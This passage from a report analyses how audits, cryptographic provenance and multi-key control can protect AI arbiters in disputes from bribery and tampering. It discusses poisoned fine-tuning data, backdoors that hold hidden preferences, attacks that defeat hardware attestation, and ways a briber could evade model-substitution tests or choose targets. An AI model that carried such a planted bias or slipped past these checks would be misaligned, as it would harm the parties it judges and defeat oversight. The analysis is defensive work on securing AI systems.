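An operator's fine-tuning set is small enough for people to read, unlike the trillions of tokens of text used in pretraining. If the set contains 1,500 awards and 15 have been altered, an auditor who checks a random 272 against the signed originals has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered award. Checking all 1,500 at 20 minutes each would take 500 hours, a modest amount of work for a provider with thousands of cases.

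Altered awards are the easiest tampering to catch. To catch an insider who left out a contractor's losses, the auditor also has to see the archive that the examples came from. If the archive contains 1,600 awards and the contractor lost 15 of the 100 left out, the omission becomes obvious. Poisoned examples that look harmless, like those in the Phantom Transfer experiments, are even harder to catch.

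System prompts are shorter than any training set, and an auditor can read every version in an afternoon. The auditor can then compare them with the change records, which show who proposed each edit, who approved it and when it took effect. The Grok edit of May 2025 bypassed code review, so an auditor could have seen that something was wrong without judging its wording. A rule that bears more heavily on homeowners is harder to judge, but the auditor can at least ask who requested it and why. These records help only if they match the system that decided the cases, which has to be proved separately.

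Auditing an arbiter's owner would require the kind of ownership records and emails that Minnesota used against the National Arbitration Forum. A company is unlikely to hand these over voluntarily, and an invited auditor lacks an attorney general's power to demand them.

### Who pays the auditor, and who may publish

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It gives the best view of an invited auditor's position. The terms of METR's access would matter just as much to an auditor checking an AI arbiter for bribery, though the assessment had nothing to do with arbitration.

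METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

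Readers can't check that conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, partway through the assessment the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

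Two features of the arrangement still protected the public. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

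The terms of outside testing vary by project. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 published in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, states that redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

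*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and some METR employees have personal ties to the industry that would probably disqualify an accountant. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but these requirements don't cover friendships or future jobs. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

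Gyges's point about revocable access seems the strongest, because a company that can end an audit can also refuse to start one. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. An arbitration provider with something to hide would find it easier to refuse an audit than to deceive the auditor.

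Auditors of an AI arbiter have an easier job than METR in one respect, because an arbitration provider can make standard claims that an auditor could verify. It could promise, for example, that swapping the parties' names in 1,000 files changes no more rulings than running the same files twice. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make such claims and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

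A provider would also have less reason to redact the results. It has to protect the parties' documents, but figures from a name-swap test wouldn't help a rival build a better model. But the auditor should keep the test files secret until the test is over and write new ones each time, so that nobody can prepare the arbiter for them.

Payment is harder to arrange. An auditor hired by the provider has the same reason to please it that arbitrators have to please the firms that select them. Unpaid audits avoid this problem, but few organisations can afford to audit every arbiter for free. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all providers and assign the auditors, so that an auditor would not lose the next contract for reporting an unwelcome result.

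### What the law requires

Illinois has passed the first state law in the US to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that California and New York don't require independent audits.

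These audits would rarely uncover a bribed arbiter. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Biased awards in a thousand insurance disputes would not count as a catastrophic risk. An arbitration provider that builds on someone else's model also isn't a large developer, so the audit doesn't cover its prompts or fine-tuning data.

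The law may help indirectly. According to Levi and colleagues, each developer must publish how it secures the weights of unreleased models against unauthorised modification, and the auditor must assess the internal controls. An engineer who wanted to plant a loyalty before release would have to get past those controls. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The state agency can charge developers a shared fee for administering the law, and a similar fee could have paid for auditors too.

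The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if they are used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. This would include an arbiter that drafts binding awards. Providers must manage risks, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and guard against data poisoning. But the Act lets providers in this category assess their own compliance, so it doesn't require an outsider to read the records. The original text applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a provider should confirm which date applies.

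### How well audits protect each channel

Audits work best when the material to inspect is short or the auditor can compare it with an earlier version. They are least effective against influence that comes after the test or leaves no trace in the system.

| Channel | Protection from audits | Most useful audit | What would probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: fine-tuning | Moderate | Reading the examples and the archive they came from | Examples crafted to look innocent |
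| Training data: pretraining | Weak | Scanning the weights; exchanging names | A preference with no trigger, or a trigger nobody thinks to try |
| System prompt | Strong, with complete records | Reading every version beside the change log | An edit that never reached the log |
| Sources read | Weak | Checking who controls each source; adding a false document to test cases | A forgery planted after the audit |
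| Updates | Strong for a general tilt | Running old and new versions on the same files | A favour for a company missing from the files |
| The developer's interests | Weak without legal powers | Tracing ownership and large customers | An understanding that nobody wrote down |

An audit that usually fails can still make a bribe more expensive. Suppose each yearly audit has a 30% chance of exposing a favour for one company, and the auditor changes the tests enough to make each year's chance independent. Over five years the chance of exposure is 83%. An engineer with $2 million to lose would then want about $1.7 million, compared with a little over $200,000 when the risk was 10%. Over the same five years, eight extra awards a year at $100,000 each would bring the company up to $4 million, so the bribe might still pay. Under a $25,000 limit on claims, the same awards would be worth at most $1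 million, which is less than the bribe.

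## Provenance: proving which model, instructions and sources were used

An auditor's finding in March that an arbiter is fair applies only to the model and prompt the auditor tested. A party who loses a case in June can't tell whether the same model and prompt decided it. A provenance record can show whether they did, if the operator makes it before anyone has a reason to alter it and other people hold copies.

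### Hall's proposal

Hall's plan for prediction markets relies on such a record. Whoever creates a market states what counts as a "yes" and specifies the model (by a time-stamped version), the prompt and the sources the model may consult. These terms go onto a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that nobody can rewrite it alone. Traders can read the terms before they bet. After the event, the same model runs with the same prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

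In the a16z crypto article, Hall argues that nobody could then change the rules midway, traders would know exactly what they were betting on, and people with money at stake would no longer make the rulings. Other markets, such as credit default swaps, have the same conflict of interest. These swaps pay out when a company or country defaults, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has happened.

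Hall concedes that models make mistakes, but thinks traders can adjust for predictable ones. If a model tends to answer "no" in doubtful cases, traders will pay less for a "yes". A homeowner in arbitration can't do the same, because the builder won't lower the price of a roof to make up for a model that gives little weight to undated photographs. Hall also expects contracts to become hard to compare if every market uses its own model and prompt. He wants platforms to start with small bets and settle on a few tested defaults, which people would still have to update periodically.

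Naming a source in advance doesn't make it a good one. One contract depended on when a US government website showed that the 2025 shutdown had ended. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website changed on November 13, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost.

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* expresses the aim of such a scheme as a condition:

$$\Pr[\hat Y \mid Y, W, \theta] = \Pr[\hat Y \mid Y, W].$$

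Here $\hat Y$ is the ruling, $Y$ is the truth, $W$ is everything else in the world, and $\theta$ is who has bet on what. The condition means that the bets make no difference to the ruling. Gensyn, which builds decentralised AI systems, notes that a potato would satisfy it, since bets can't influence a potato, so a neutral judge also has to be accurate. Fixing the model and prompt before betting opens nearly satisfies the condition, unless a bettor can change what the model reads, as the edited map of Myrnohrad shows.

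### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number. Changing one comma in a prompt produces a completely different number, and finding two files with the same number by trial would take around $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make. An ordinary server can hash several hundred gigabytes of weights in minutes, so the method is practical even for large models.

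The parties have to trust the hash function, and older ones have failed. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. An operator who could produce two prompts with the same hash could publish the hash of a fair prompt and run a biased one. Nobody has found such a pair for SHA-256.

An operator such as the AAA can also use a hash to commit to a prompt it wants to keep secret. The operator could publish the hash now and show the prompt to an auditor or a court later. An outsider might guess a short prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matched, so the operator should add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it.

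### A log that keeps its old entries

An operator could still replace an old hash with a new one and claim that it had always been there. An append-only log makes this detectable by combining all the entries into one number, called the root. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$$r = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The log's operator signs and publishes $r$, which changes if anybody alters an entry. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$. Anyone can combine these with $h_3$ and see whether the result is $r$. In a log of 100,000 entries, the proof takes 17 such numbers, or about half a kilobyte.

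This works only if outsiders keep the old roots, since the operator could otherwise rebuild the whole log. The operator could also show one log to insurers and another to homeowners, and the two groups would find out only by comparing roots. A blockchain makes this comparison automatically. A few courts or universities that stored each day's root would do nearly as well, at almost no cost. The check can detect a single flipped bit. In 2021, one such error left one of DigiCert's logs of website certificates inconsistent with its published root, and the log had to stop taking new entries.

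A more likely failure is that somebody leaves an entry out, as happened with xAI's published prompts. Ordinary service records don't fill that gap. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Amazon's Bedrock service logs calls to a model only if the customer turns logging on, and the log shows that a call took place but not which weights produced the answer. A contract could make an award invalid unless the log contains fingerprints of everything used to produce the award, but somebody would still have to show that the machine ran the prompt in the log.

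### Processors that sign for their software

Attestation is one way to show this. Some server processors can run a program in protected memory that other software on the machine, including the owner's, can't read or change. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the log. If the program also reports the hashes of the weights and prompt it loads, the user learns which arbiter is running. Recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of a model's calculations.

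With the right settings, the protection now slows models only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with and without it on one server. Well-configured protected models produced about 1–3% less text per second, and a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four GPUs. Poor settings reduced speed by 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

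Users have to trust several parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, lists AMD's factories, keys and firmware, along with whoever houses the machine, who must not physically attack it. In a cloud data centre, the company that houses the machine usually also runs the software the user is trying to guard against.

Three physical attacks became public in 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail followed within weeks on the newer type. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) needed access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, while earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000. They extracted a secret signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false statements about what any machine was running. They also passed NVIDIA's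 attestation while running programs with no protection. Intel indicated that a software update can't fix current processors, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. With that secret, an attacker could make a machine with outdated, vulnerable firmware appear up to date.

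Chuang and colleagues recommend checking where a machine is, or accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a statement forged on anyone else's machine would fail. Both ideas assume that the attacker has no physical access to the approved machines. If an arbitration provider rents machines from a large cloud company, a briber would need someone inside the data centre as well as the provider's engineer. If the provider keeps the machines in its own building, the people whom the parties distrust already have physical access.

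### Proofs of the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. Each reply can then come with a proof that those weights produced it, without revealing anything about the weights.

To check the proof, nobody has to repeat the calculation. The developer's software expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so if the points come from a set $F$, a false equation passes a test with probability at most

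$$\frac{d}{|F|}.$$

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws most of these points from a set of about $2^{124}$ numbers. In each round of the proof, the chance that a false claim goes undetected is at most about $2^{-103}$.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which produces proofs for a 400-billion-parameter model at about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

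| System | Largest model with a full proof | What a proof covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 72–94 times the GPU time of a normal run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | A whole reply, in up to 16,384 tokens of text | 41–50 times the time of a normal run; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |

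Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but length still is. FlashProve's 1,024 tokens are roughly 750 words, shorter than many exhibits. Sable's limit is about 12,000 words, enough for a small dispute. An operator whose arbiter works in steps, as the AAA's does, could prove each step separately and use hashes to show that each step's output became the next step's input.

Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check the model's random choice of words, and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. An award could therefore lose its final section, such as the one on the builder's counterclaim, and still have a valid proof. Sable checks both the random choices and where the reply ends, but it is meant for open models, because about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

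Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, although on two other models the change lowered scores on standard tests by less than two points. An operator should test the whole-number version as a different judge before fingerprinting it.

Other methods avoid this by checking random samples of the normal calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adapts sampling to closed services and includes their hidden system prompts in the commitment. But with the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass.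 Lowering that limit to 10% takes 6.6 times as much work. Such a check would catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper model, which is Song's aim, but it could miss a briber's change, which may be only one word, from "dismissed" to "allowed".

The mathematics behind these systems doesn't help if the software departs from it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and its running code all agree. The code is at least public, but noze found in August 2026 that the start-up Attestable, which said it had solved the problem, had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat its tests.

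### Getting the same answer twice

Soon after Hall's article appeared in January 2026, Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objected that a model may not give the same answer twice. A losing trader could run the same model with the same prompt and get the opposite ruling, and nobody could say which was right.

The answers vary for two reasons. One is the random choice of tokens, which an operator can control by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The other is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A GPU makes billions of such additions, and Solberg notes that their order can depend on how many requests the server handles together. If a rounding difference changes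 one token, everything after it changes too.

Exact repetition is possible under controlled conditions. According to Bankless, the company EigenAI says it got identical outputs in all of 10,000 test runs, with little loss of speed, by using identical GPUs and software that always adds in the same order. Whole-number models such as Solberg's avoid the problem because whole numbers give the same total in any order.

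Exact repetition also prevents a simple fraud. If an operator can run a case as often as it likes and keep the result it prefers, a party that would win one run with probability $w$ wins at least one of five with probability

$$1-(1-w)^5.$$

If the operator runs a case five times and can pick the ruling a party wants, a party with a 50% chance of winning a single run gets its preferred result 97% of the time, and one with a 20% chance gets it 67% of the time. Every ruling would still come from the right model and prompt. To prevent this, the operator has to run the case only once, with a seed it didn't choose. Each party could supply a random number, publishing its hash first so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. The software would combine the two numbers into a seed after filings close, because a party that knew the seed earlier and had a copy of the model could keep rewriting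 its brief until it won.

A repeatable ruling can still be arbitrary. If 100 seeds would produce 55 wins for the builder and 45 for the homeowner, the winner depends on which seed is fixed. An operator could run all 100 and send a case that close to a human arbitrator.

### Closed models

With a closed model such as OpenAI's, a customer sees the version name but not the weights. Putting that name on a blockchain doesn't stop the developer from changing the model behind it. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* criticizes judges built on closed services for this reason, though Gensyn offers a rival product. A proof system like FlashProve could eventually let developers commit to weights without revealing them. Until then, customers must rely on statistical tests.

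One such test compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. The tester runs each prompt many times on the copy, scores the replies, and ranks the service's reply among them. If both are the same model, every rank is equally likely. If the service's replies keep ranking near one end, the models differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that this test detected replacements among five open models better than two older tests.

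Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can cause false alarms in tests for model substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. It stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tried, and detected a service that replaced the model in 10% of replies using a few hundred requests, which cost a few cents.

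These tests work well against a reseller that swaps models to save money, but poorly against a briber. Someone who switches models only when a certain insurer is a party will send every test request to the promised model. The switch could also happen partway through a case. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies a relay that uses the promised model for the first four turns of a conversation and a substitute for the rest. The substitute may pick up the first model's style from the earlier text. In an arbitration, the promised model could write the summaries and a different model could write the award.

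### One case from contract to award

Suppose a homeowner and a builder agree that an AI arbiter will decide any dispute about a new roof. The arbiter uses an open model and does not change from the filing of a claim until the award. The operator could keep the following record.

| When | What the operator fingerprints | Who holds copies |
|---|---|---|
| The parties sign the contract | The weights, software, prompt and list of permitted sources | The operator and an independent archive; the parties hold the hashes |
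| The homeowner files a claim | The version that will decide it, with any changes since the contract | The same |
| The parties file exhibits | Each file, and the exact text that the software extracts from it | Both parties and the archive |
| Filings close | The seed | Both parties and the archive |
| The model runs | The input and output of every step, with an attestation | The archive, under seal |
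| The arbitrator signs | The draft award and the final award | The parties hold the final award; the archive holds both |

If the homeowner loses, they can hash their own files to confirm that the model received the survey they submitted. They can also check whether the prompt changed between the contract and the claim, and ask why if it did. The archive can rerun the case with the recorded seed and report whether the model produces the same draft. It can also tell the homeowner whether the arbitrator changed the result, without releasing the draft. Few homeowners would do any of this themselves, so the operator or a consumer group should provide a program that does it.

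The contract also has to specify what happens if a check fails. If a failed check reversed the ruling, every losing party would have a reason to bribe someone to damage the record. A new hearing before a human arbitrator is safer, although a party that expects to lose might still bribe someone to get one.

The checks show only that the operator used the arbiter both parties had agreed to. The homeowner still wouldn't know whether the prompt was fair or whether the model had a hidden preference for builders.

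### Records of training data and sources

For a fine-tuned arbiter, the record should begin before the contract, with the hash of the original model, each training example and its supplier's name, the training software, the seed and the finished weights. If the software is deterministic, an examiner can repeat the training and check that it produces the same weights. That would expose an employee who replaced the weights afterwards. Repeating the training wouldn't expose poisoned examples, but the record would show who supplied them, which makes supplying them riskier.

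An operator that wants to keep its training data private could offer a proof instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), committing to the weights took 124–142 seconds per billion parameters. Proving the work for a 512-token challenge took 130.6 seconds on the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, but such a challenge covers only a tiny part of a training run.

A record of pretraining data would cover trillions of tokens, mostly written by strangers, so nobody could vouch for each page. It would be most useful after tampering was discovered. If a journalist exposed thousands of planted articles, operators could check the record to see which models had been trained on them, instead of having to take the developer's word for it.

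Parties can also time-stamp their own evidence. If the homeowner photographs a leak and puts the photograph's hash in a public log that day, the builder can't later claim that the homeowner made the picture for the hearing. As with saved copies of sources, the time stamp doesn't prove that the leak was genuine.

Signed measurements have the same weakness. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that relied on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. Authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor, perhaps with something like a hairdryer. Digitally signing every reading would not have helped, because the sensor would have signed the false temperature too.

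### Unchanged does not mean honest

A fingerprint can show that a model hasn't changed since it was fingerprinted, but not whether it was already compromised. A model with a backdoor still has a valid hash, and it can also pass attestation and produce correct zero-knowledge proofs.

The US elliptic-curve standards show how long such doubts can last. Many of today's digital signatures rely on elliptic curves. For a standard adopted in 2000, the National Security Agency supplied unexplained numbers, called seeds, from which a published procedure generates the curves. Anyone could confirm that the curves came from those seeds, but not how the agency had obtained the seeds. Some people suspected that it had chosen seeds that produced curves it could break.

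In 2023, more than two decades later, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could work out where the seeds came from. If the agency had published at the start a record of how it obtained them, people would have had far less reason for suspicion.

An operator could raise the same doubt by trying 50 prompts, choosing the one that helps insurers most and fingerprinting only that one. The operator should therefore record in advance which prompts and models it will compare and how it will choose between them, then publish all the results.

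### Provenance for each channel

Provenance protects best against secret changes to the model, instructions or sources the parties agreed on, and much less against bias that was there from the start.

| Channel | Protection from provenance | What a good record shows | What would probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: fine-tuning | Moderate | Who supplied each example, and whether the weights match the recorded training | Poisoned examples that went into the record |
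| Training data: pretraining | Weak | Which models learned from a text already known to be planted | Planted text that nobody has identified |
| System prompt | Strong, with attestation or a proof | The exact wording behind each award | A tilt in the original wording |
| Sources read | Moderate | Whether a document has changed, and by when it existed | A source that was false from the start |
| Updates | Strong for open models; weak where users see only a version name | Which version decided each case | A biased version that the operator adopts openly |
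| The developer's interests | Weak | When the rules changed, and who approved the change | Rules that favoured the owner from the beginning |

A record also makes a bribe less valuable. If an engineer's secret edit biases 50 awards, a log that links each award to its prompt lets the operator find all 50 and offer new hearings. The party that paid for the edit could then lose the $5 million it gained. A careful briber would instead approach the people who choose the model and write its prompt, before they record the first fingerprint.

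## Multiparty control: dividing the power to change the arbiter and to decide

If one person chooses the model and writes the prompt, a briber only has to win over that person. Multiparty control means that no single party can change the arbiter or decide a case. An operator can require several people to approve a new model or prompt, and can have several models or people decide each case. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a panel of three models gives little protection if one employee writes the prompt for all three.

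### Requiring several keys

Under an $m$-of-$n$ rule, $n$ people each hold a digital key, and at least $m$ of them must approve a change. Each approves by signing the hash of the new weights or prompt. The machines that run the arbiter do not run any version with fewer than $m$ valid signatures.

Suppose a briber controls each keyholder independently with probability $p$, and honest keyholders always reject a corrupt change. The chance that the change still gets enough signatures is

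$$\sum_{k=m}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to repair the arbiter, because keyholders lose keys, go on holiday and disagree. The table assumes five keyholders, each with a 5% chance of being under the briber's control and a 10% chance of failing to sign an honest repair. These figures are invented.

| Signatures needed | A corrupt change passes | An honest repair fails |
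|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five people to agree seems sensible here. Five people who can each act alone are worse than one, since the briber can try all of them.

But bribers choose their targets, so the probabilities make the rule look safer than it is. At the earlier price of a little over $200,000 a person, three signatures would cost just over $600,000, still far less than the $5 million a year that a 1% tilt was worth. The risk of being reported is a greater deterrent, because the briber has to make three offers. If each person approached has a 30% chance of reporting the offer, there is only a 34% chance that all three stay quiet. Rewards for reporting, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, would reduce that chance further.

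### Who holds the keys

For an arbiter of insurance claims, the insurers might choose one of five keyholders and a consumer organisation another. The arbitration institution, a court and a university could each appoint one of the other three. If any three keyholders could approve a change, the insurers' keyholder and two allies could pass one over the consumer keyholder's objection. The operator could prevent this by also requiring signatures from both the insurers' and the consumers' keyholders, but then either could block a repair. Insurers would want to keep a prompt that already favoured them, so both sides need to agree on the first version before the rule takes effect.

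The rules also have to cover deadlock. The old version can stay in use if the disputed change is routine, and human arbitrators can take over if the change is meant to fix a serious flaw. A keyholder can also be won over slowly, perhaps by the prospect of a job with an insurer, so short terms and a ban on later employment by either side would help.

The internet's address system already relies on such a rule. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, keeps the master key for signing the top of that system at two sites. Each site has seven outside keyholders, and at least three must attend before staff can use the key. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people would have to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. That protects mainly against theft, and both people can work for Anthropic, so it would be more reliable at stopping a rogue engineer than at stopping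 an order from the company's leaders. The code review that xAI promised after the Grok incidents had the same limitation.

Two cryptocurrency thefts show how a rule requiring several approvals can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In 2022, attackers stole about $600 million from the Ronin network, which required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys and still had an old permission to use a fifth, so the attackers needed to break into only one company. In 2025, attackers altered the web page on which staff at the exchange Bybit reviewed transfers. The several people who signed all relied on that false display, and the attackers took about $1.5 billion.

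Keyholders who approve a new prompt based on the operator's summary would have the same problem. Each should compute the hash on their own machine and have somebody independent run the old and new versions on test cases. Few consumer organisations could do this without help, so the provider would have to pay for an expert it does not choose.

### Three models instead of one

Dividing the decision itself might mean asking three models from different developers and following the majority. If a briber controls each model independently with probability $p$, the chance of controlling exactly two is $3p^2(1-p)$ and the chance of controlling all three is $p^3$. Together these give

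$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

A 5% risk for each model becomes a risk of about 0.7% for the panel.

That improvement depends on independence. Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a cause that would capture all three models at once. Each model then has a separate risk $r$ of about 2.06%, and the panel's risk is

$$0.03+0.97\,(3r^2-2r^3)\approx 3.1\%.$$

Adding more models would barely help, because the shared cause alone accounts for 3%.

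Several causes could plausibly affect all three models at once. Developers collect much of the same public text, so one poisoning campaign could reach all three models. The models also read the same exhibits, and a string that fools one AI judge can fool another that the attacker never tested. One contractor might write all three prompts, and one cloud company might run all three models. If a single model summarises the case for the whole panel, whoever captures that model can mislead the others.

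### How often models make the same mistakes

Studies of honest mistakes give some idea of how independent the models are. They don't measure capture, but models that learned the same errors from the same text could also learn the same planted preference.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator that picked its panel by brand name could therefore end up with two judges that make nearly the same errors.

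Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task that resembles reading a contract. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. To express how much independent information a panel contains, the study uses

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

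where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $\rho=0.39$, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may have been defensible readings. But close disputes have that quality too.

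Stronger models don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs. The six leading models are GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
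| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| Five small open models | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

If three judges were each right 92% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, because their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. In the earlier example, a shared cause that accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points of each judge's risk implies a similar correlation, 0.59. If capture is as correlated across models as ordinary errors are, the panel's risk would be nearer 3% than the 0.7% expected of independent judges.

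Of the panels that Hossain and colleagues tried, the mixture of all eleven models contained the most independent information, because leading models shared few errors with open ones. It was less accurate than the three-model panel on these 400 pairs, though more accurate on a second dataset (71.3% against 68.0%). A mixture can also be easier to capture, because an attacker can download open models and practise on them. An attacker who captures all five open models needs only one more vote for a majority of eleven.

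Agreement between confident models isn't much reassurance either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong answers to 6 of 46 difficult science questions, though this is a small sample. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it across runs, so asking each model again would not have exposed those mistakes.

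### Using disagreement as an alarm

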